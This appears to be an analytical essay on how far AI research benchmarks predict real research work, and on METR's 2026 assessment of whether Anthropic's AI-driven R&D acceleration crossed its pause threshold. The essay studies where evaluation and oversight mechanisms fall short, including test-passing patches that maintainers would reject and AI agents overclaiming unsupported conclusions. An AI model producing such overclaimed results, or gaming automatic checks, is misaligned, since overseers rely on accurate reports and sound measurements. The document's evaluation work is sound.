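RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, consists of seven self-contained machine-learning engineering problems. On most of them, the agent can call a scoring function to learn exactly how good its current solution is (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *PaperBench*, introduces a broader test from OpenAI.

One scored task of this kind is to speed up the training of a small language model. Suppose the agent starts with code that trains the model to a set quality in ten minutes. It changes the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, and training now takes nine minutes, so it keeps the change. It then feeds in more text per step, but the model falls short of the required quality, so it undoes that change. The agent can repeat this hundreds of times without human help because every run produces a number that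 it can compare with the last one.

PaperBench is closer to a research project. The agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with a sheet of clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write all the code needed to reproduce the paper's experiments, and it may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. The testers then run its code on a fresh machine from a single script, and a language model grades the result against a rubric the agent has not seen.

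One of the papers, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about predicting which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update. Its marking scheme is a tree of 1,146 requirements. Some concern code, such as whether the agent has written a program that collects a certain model's answers on a certain dataset and grades them. Others concern execution, such as whether the comparison of prediction methods has run on every model and dataset in the paper. The rest concern results. For example, the paper reports that its method predicted less well without one of its components, and the marker checks whether the agent's numbers show the same drop. The marker passes or fails each of the lowest-level requirements, then takes weighted averages up the tree to reach a single percentage.

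Partial credit makes that percentage hard to interpret. Suppose one branch of the tree has a code item, an execution item and a result item of equal weight. An agent that writes correct code but never gets it to run scores 33%, and one that gets it running but obtains the wrong numbers scores 67%, though neither has replicated the result. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version that marks only the code, against 24.4% on the full test with the same set-up. Even within this one benchmark, writing plausible code was a poor guide to getting an experiment to work. The two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so one explained less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

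Starace and colleagues also hired eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 averaged 26.6%. The model led at first, mostly because of the progress it made in its first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Tripling o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its average across all 20 papers only from 24.4% to 26.0%. RE-Bench had already shown the same pattern, with agents ahead of people on short time budgets and behind on long ones. The PaperBench comparison slightly favors people, because it uses the best of three human attempts but the average of three model runs.

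Those results are out of date. The best model in OpenAI's main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, and models have improved greatly since. By mid-2026, agents had beaten expert humans on several automatically scored tasks, including speeding up the training of GPT-2-level models and improving the software that runs automated experiments. For tasks of this kind, the earlier finding that humans lead after a day's work is no longer evidence that research automation is far away.

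### What the tests leave out

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Existing tests mostly cover the software engineering in the middle stages. Chan and colleagues conclude that a rising score can be evidence that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is.

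PaperBench gives the agent a question that somebody else has chosen. The agent also knows that the question has a good answer, because a conference has accepted the paper. A researcher starting a project doesn't know that, and much of the skill is noticing early that an idea won't work.

Real projects also lack a scoring function, so the researcher has to judge whether a result is true. Suppose that one idea in twenty works. If a test scores every attempt accurately, an agent that tries 50 ideas has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. Without such a test, the agent has to rely on ordinary experiments, which might wrongly show a benefit for 5% of the ideas that don't work. Its 50 attempts would then produce on average 2.5 real improvements and 2.4 false ones, even if the experiments never missed a real one. Nearly half of the improvements it reported would be false, and trying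 500 ideas would not lower that share. An agent can therefore make up for mediocre ideas on a scored test by trying many of them, but it can do this much less when it must check its own findings.

Feedback is also slower and more expensive in a real laboratory than in these tests. PaperBench gave each agent one modest graphics processor and up to 12 hours in most runs. Chan and colleagues describe supervising a large training run as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions. Somebody has to decide which experiments get scarce chips, and a wrong choice may waste weeks. An agent that needs 50 tries to find an improvement works very well when each try costs a dollar, but it is useless when each costs a million.

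Finally, PaperBench doesn't test whether agents can work with existing code. They write everything from scratch, whereas the open-source projects in METR's first trial of AI tools averaged 1.1 million lines. New code in a project that size has to fit conventions and dependencies that no task description lists.

Some newer benchmarks are meant to fill these gaps. *Into the Unknown* gives agents open scientific problems, and *ARE-bench* (2026) tests them in real researchers' sessions and workspaces. Both are too recent to have a track record of predicting anything.

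### Two research questions and six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of that question so far. They took the central questions of two submissions to the NeurIPS conference that were not yet public, so an agent could neither look up nor remember the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have drifted from its usual inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, rented graphics processors and access to the open web. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's write-up as they would a conference submission.

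Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours based on small experiments, and never tried a new one in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline. It argued instead that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents could consult AI reviewers, and the review tool built into their set-up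 never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they left more than half of their running budget unspent.

Twelve collaborators forecast the results before the experiment. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The engineering went better than nearly all of them expected, which is consistent with the agents' scores on the earlier tests. This suggests that results on such tests do carry over to the engineering part of research, but the tests did not predict the problems in the other parts.

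Two failures are a small sample. If the two questions were a random draw from AI research, failing both would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above 78%. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Their bias could affect the explanation of why the agents failed, since Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got locked into an early belief. It matters less for the verdict that they failed, because both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which is enough for a conference to reject them unread.

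A weak harness might also have held the agents back, and one bug forced repeated restarts, including 14 in one run. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. Nearly all the earlier failures recurred, though this agent found a realistic dataset, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The finding therefore holds for two strong models from mid-2026. It doesn't cover models released since, or Anthropic's Fable 5, whose ability to do frontier AI research the company had deliberately limited.

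Other groups have tested automated research by submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review. In 2025, one system had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. But peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If each of a system's papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would get at least one accepted 65% of the time. Anyone applying a pause rule based on accepted papers would therefore need to know how many the developer had submitted.

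### Developers with and without AI

Controlled trials test whether AI's benchmark performance carries over to real work by measuring how much faster people work with it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

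According to METR (2026), the best models of the time could solve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of usefulness would have predicted a speed-up. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown they found and saw evidence for five, many of them specific to large, mature projects with strict standards. They warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and it should not be used to describe AI in late 2026. It still shows how much benchmark scores and people's own impressions can differ from AI's actual effect on real work.

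METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In METR (2026), the estimates had moved towards a speed-up. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

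Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI does three of them ten times as fast and the others 1.1 times as fast. Over all ten, AI speeds up the developer by a factor of 1.5. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the measured speedup will be 1.1.

METR has also tried methods that take fewer resources. In METR (2026), a language model read 5,305 records of seven METR employees working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimated how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. In a survey in METR (2026), technical workers reported a median gain of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. The table converts the trial results into speeds, where 1 means no change.

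| Evidence | AI in use | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 16 developers | Early 2025 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, new recruits | From August 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Records of METR staff | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13, on assisted tasks only |
| Survey | Spring 2026 | 3 (self-reported) |

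The figures rise over time, but the methods also get weaker down the table, so it is unclear how much of the rise is real. Survey respondents believed AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. METR staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Time saved on assisted tasks also overstates the gain, because it includes hours for code that would not have been worth writing by hand, as Epoch AI notes in its analysis of the public code for OpenAI's Codex.

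### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's maintainer study, published in March 2026, compares an automatic score with human judgement of the same work. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others were correct but verbose or didn't match the project's style.

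Maintainers are not consistent either. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would count as scoring 50%. The corrected acceptance rates were still about 24 points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 bug reports and found one where the tests had rejected a good fix. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more errors of that kind, but it examined only problems that its model repeatedly failed. The two results are compatible. Tests probably accept too many bad patches on ordinary problems and reject too many good ones on the hardest problems, and a threshold near the top of the scale would depend on those hardest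 problems.

If the gap were constant, a pause rule could account for it by setting the threshold 24 points higher. The gap may have been widening by about ten points a year, but METR calls the evidence for this weak, and the trend mostly disappears when the sample includes only the leading model of each period. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer as a human developer would, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study is therefore sound evidence that a benchmark pass once meant less than it appeared to, but it gives little indication of how much a pass means now.

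### What happens to the extra code

Companies have far more data on AI-assisted work than any trial, but most of it measures activity. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Under the strict bottleneck formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose 1.3-fold, then coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. That share is plausible for ordinary software, but it may differ in an AI laboratory, where a release is a small part of the output and experiments matter more.

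Review is one place where the extra code piles up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company through a "2x mandate". The share of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes were larger, and the company merged them as often as others of similar size, but they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Human reviewers did not get faster, so the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

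That may not have lowered quality, since the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly across the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and people reviewed those less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most heavily more than how reviewers treat AI code. Both studies cover ordinary development work, and they suggest that the number of merged changes will rise when AI automates part of research, whether or not research itself speeds up.

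On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An 80% success rate on such tasks would therefore mean that agents completed fewer than 40% of them without help.

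Naam, the author and investor mentioned earlier, looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads the trend as flat, while horizons on METR's test tasks were doubling every few months over the same period. His reading deserves some caution, because staff tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, and harder tasks of the same length would hold the figure down. But unlike the trials, it is based on real work at a frontier laboratory.

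### A seventeenfold gain on one test

Anthropic's training-code test, described earlier, shows that a score can rise much faster than the pace of research. Claude's speed-up on the test grew 17-fold in eleven months, from about 3x to about 52x, but the pace of AI progress rose far less. Epoch AI's capabilities index went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. The November argument over Anthropic's research threshold was about whether the pace of progress had doubled.

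The two numbers differ for several reasons. A skilled person can make the test code four times as fast in a working day, so it evidently has a lot of room for improvement, much more than code that a laboratory has already spent months tuning. Training code is also only one of many inputs to AI progress. And the index has no fixed unit, so 16 points now may be a larger advance than 16 points in 2024. Even so, anyone writing a pause rule based on the training-code result would have had to pick a threshold between 3 and 52, with no way to tell from the result which number corresponds to a doubling of progress.

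The test measures a useful skill. An AI that makes training code faster frees computing power for other experiments, and it does in minutes or hours work that used to take an engineer days.

### When the tests might transfer better

The argument that weak transfer is no longer a problem depends partly on how laboratories work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined targets. Much of a laboratory's effort goes into lowering training loss (a model's prediction error), cutting costs and raising scores, all of which can be measured. If most progress comes from this work, research-engineering tests closely resemble what laboratories do, and the failure of two agents to write a good conference paper is irrelevant.

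There is some evidence for this view. Kirgis and colleagues list, among other results, an automated research project by Wen and colleagues (2026), in which parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents outperformed a human comparison group on this question from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. The human comparison was limited, and the researchers had first reduced the question to improving something measurable, the performance of the resulting model. But people often reduce research questions this way, and if agents can do the work that follows, humans may be left only with the job of making the questions measurable. OpenAI likewise advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues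 point out that Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's role.

The missing skills may also arrive quickly. In the six-day experiment, AI reviewers flagged many of the faults that the human reviewers found most damning. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its scores to train agents on open-ended research by trial and reward, as they have done with code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

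OpenAI's research-intern claim is consistent with their results, since a well-defined task lasting a few days differs from an open question that took its authors months. OpenAI also made the measurement itself, using its own definition. A laboratory could have a useful AI intern without having an automated researcher. A high score on RE-Bench or PaperBench would look the same whether the laboratory had only the intern or both, which is a problem for a pause rule based on such a score.

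A threshold could still work if someone often measured how well benchmark scores transfer to real work and adjusted the threshold to match. Judging by the last few years, the adjustments would have to be large and frequent. A rule written in mid-2025, with the first METR trial in mind, would have discounted benchmark scores heavily, and by the end of that year the discount was probably too big. No randomised trial covers models released after mid-2026, and such trials are getting harder to run because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, and expects to keep redesigning its methods as models improve.

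## What happened when Anthropic's research threshold came into question in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its automated research tests. Those tests also did not measure the pace of progress or the replacement of whole teams, which were what its threshold concerned. Over the next nine months, the company instead judged its position from staff surveys, the share of research that its Claude models led, and the slope of a capabilities index. In August it concluded that it was still below the threshold. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, METR cast doubt on that conclusion, and Anthropic declared the threshold met later that month.

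### Asking the staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey gave it little support. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

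METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. This included METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Evidence that appears after release comes too late to serve as a pause trigger.

According to *wunan's Shortform*, one of Anthropic's system cards described all the company's AI research tests as close to saturation. It also reported employees' own estimates of how much AI increased their output. Among heavy users, the median was 2x and the mean was above 3x. A gap like that appears when a few people give very high answers, as with replies of 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, which have a median of 2 and a mean of 3.2. Neither figure shows whether progress had doubled, because both measure output per person.

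### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published figures from its R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript, describes the share as work that Claude does end to end.

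The index is a poor measure of research speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude's part now takes no human time, and everything else goes at the old pace, research would run $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast, well short of double. The index can also stay near zero while research accelerates. In February it stood below 1%, yet METR later dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to about October 2025. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which the index does not count because it measures only the share of work that Claude leads.

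The index is better suited to the other branch of Anthropic's threshold, the full substitution of its research staff, and some people have used it to forecast when that will happen. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through only the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while a logistic curve through them, like those used earlier for benchmark scores, reaches it in October 2026.

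### From benchmark scores to an acceleration factor

The November dispute centred on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI gives each model one score, and the rate at which scores rise gives an acceleration factor.

The calculation begins with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a score in each cell that someone has filled. Epoch's index applies a method from exam marking called item response theory. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the benchmark's difficulty $d_b$:

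$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m-d_b)}},$$

where $a_b$ measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing the whole table. A model's index value is its fitted ability, rescaled to convenient units.

If two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160 and both have a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 165 scores 92% and 62%. The gains are 19 points on one test and 35 on the other, but both correspond to the same 15-point rise in ability on the index. The harder test still separates models after the easier one saturates, so an index can stay useful longer than any benchmark in it, as long as someone keeps adding hard ones.

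The next step is to give each model a date. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's work, explains that for models Anthropic never released, METR used the day on which most employees got access. METR then fitted one trend to the models before October 2025 and another to those after it. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two slopes:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}.$$

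dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post that redraws METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR's factor of 1.9 then implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

A ratio of slopes depends on the scale, even though it has no units. Suppose Anthropic's best model stood at 135 in October 2024, 150 in October 2025 and 179 in October 2026. The yearly gains are 15 and 29, a ratio of 1.9. Suppose also that the hard benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the method assumes, so that every distance above 150 should shrink by a third. The last model moves to about 169, the second gain falls to 19 and the ratio falls to 1.3. The models keep their order, and a suitably adjusted formula would predict the same scores. The benchmark results determine the ranking, but the spacing comes largely from an assumption about difficulty.

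METR tested this assumption by trying other distributions of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly three times the old pace), and that most of the alternatives fitted the scores about equally well. A pause rule set at a doubling on an index would therefore have to specify the statistical model as well as the benchmarks.

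### From August to early November

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

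On an index that used to gain 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times that rate is less than half a point a year. dprkay notes that some models on METR's graph appear to be versions of the same underlying model with the same date, yet their scores differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. No index could be precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

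Two later system cards put the speed-up at 1.5x or more (Claude Opus 5.5, from late September) and about 1.7x (Claude Haiku 5.5), according to thezvi. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

| Date (2026) | Statement | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
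| August | Anthropic, public Risk Report | Not yet 2x |
| August | Anthropic, private Risk Report | Just below 2x, plausibly above |
| Late September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| By early November | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| 5 November | METR, benchmark index only | 1.9x |
| 5 November | METR, overall judgment | About 2x |

The rows are not a time series because each statement was based on different data or a different method. An outsider who followed only the published figures would have seen "not yet 2x", then at least 1.5x, then 1.7x, and might reasonably have concluded that the threshold was some way off. But the private report had already put the company at the edge of the threshold in August.

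### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published the outside check as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, headcount, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded especially sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, though METR says it did so in only a few cases.

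METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and it did not ask to. The benchmark scores therefore came from Anthropic, the company whose threshold was in question, using whatever harness and budget it had chosen. If Anthropic had improved its harness partway through the series, part of the gain would have come from the software around the models rather than the models themselves. KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the AI companies it works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

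The unreleased models strongly affected the result. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, which finished in August or September, and Model 4, which finished in September or October. Based on public models alone, thezvi writes, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and according to 80,000 Hours he now says he was seriously wrong.

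METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project held this view. The index alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about difficulty that produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

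Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

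Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, because a faster race would worsen the risk that METR was investigating. It is a weaker reason to withhold the size of the speed-up, which KSL reports the redactions also kept METR from estimating in more detail. thezvi, who would have preferred fewer redactions, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

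### How firm the doubling is

80,000 Hours considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came out of a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress since then has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On the round numbers above, a jump of 8 points would leave 21 of the year's 29 points to steady progress, 1.4 times the old 15. dprkay's version, a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the graph quite well.

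METR argues that progress did not simply jump once and return to its earlier pace, and the newest unreleased models support this, since they kept gaining after Mythos. But there could have been both a jump and a lasting increase in pace, and the data on the graph do not show how much each contributed. The difference matters because the threshold concerns a lasting rate. A jump from one large run does not recur unless the company makes another leap in scale, whereas a doubled rate adds an extra year's worth of progress every year.

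Anthropic's earlier pace could also have been unusually slow. METR says this may have led it to overestimate the acceleration, and the possibility is hard to rule out with one company's models. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other developers' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

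METR, however, repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and certain models left out, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version showed progress about twice as fast. The assumption about difficulty is the weak point, and the other choices seem to matter much less. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark slope was only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and was never the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

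Outsiders have a graph that is consistent with anything from a modest acceleration to a large one, and METR's judgment that the rest of the evidence points to the upper part of that range. That judgment deserves considerable weight, because METR gave Anthropic's February report a tough review and declined to endorse any of its own time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a regulator or a rival could enforce a pause rule only if they could examine the evidence themselves.

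### How much of it AI caused

A doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. 80,000 Hours says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. By October 2026, METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and without it Anthropic would still have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before.

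The evidence METR could publish is circumstantial. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers described the kind of change one would expect. One said colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, but the threshold requires only that a substantial AI share be plausible, so half of METR's figure would probably be enough to meet it.

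Employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. In October they rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

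Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless finds the 12x figure surprisingly close to what the doubling implies. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted report, and she presents her calculation as rough. AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, software has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the software speedup, to 4x to 9x. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so maintaining the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final estimate is roughly 10x.

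The agreement does little to confirm either number. Greenblatt gives labour a slightly different weight, an exponent of 0.55. With that weight and equal contributions from chips and software, a true labour gain of 12x would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. If employees overstate their gain by a factor of two, the true gain is 6x and overall progress is 1.8 times as fast. Both results are within METR's plausible range but on opposite sides of the threshold. A twofold error in an emoji poll would not be surprising, since participants in METR's first trial of AI tools were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

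### Whether and when Anthropic crossed

On 5 November, METR also published a review of the research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

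Cotra goes further, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic's own statements were close to this by then. In the same week, it warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's choice of baseline counts against Cotra's reading. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest earlier pace over at least three model generations. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 17 index points a year instead of 15, the recent pace would be 1.7 times as fast rather than 1.9. However, the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, which supports Cotra's reading. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident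 and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. A company already at 1.9 times its earlier pace that saw no such bottleneck could hardly claim not to expect a doubling.

According to 80,000 Hours, a later version of the filing stated that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, given both the current pace and what it expected of its next models. Zinner's account emphasises the future models. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. Anthropic therefore made the decisive disclosure to prospective shareholders. METR's findings had come out before it, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have declared the crossing as soon without them.

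Accounting for the uncertainty could have prompted action earlier. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the factor on the index was 2 or more. With the same relative uncertainty, the Haiku card's 1.7x would have given a chance of between 15% and 20%. Under the rule in the first section, a developer who thinks pausing too late is nine times as bad as pausing too early should already have acted on the Haiku figure. In its August statement, Anthropic instead compared a central estimate with the threshold, which amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad.

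### Confirmation months after the event

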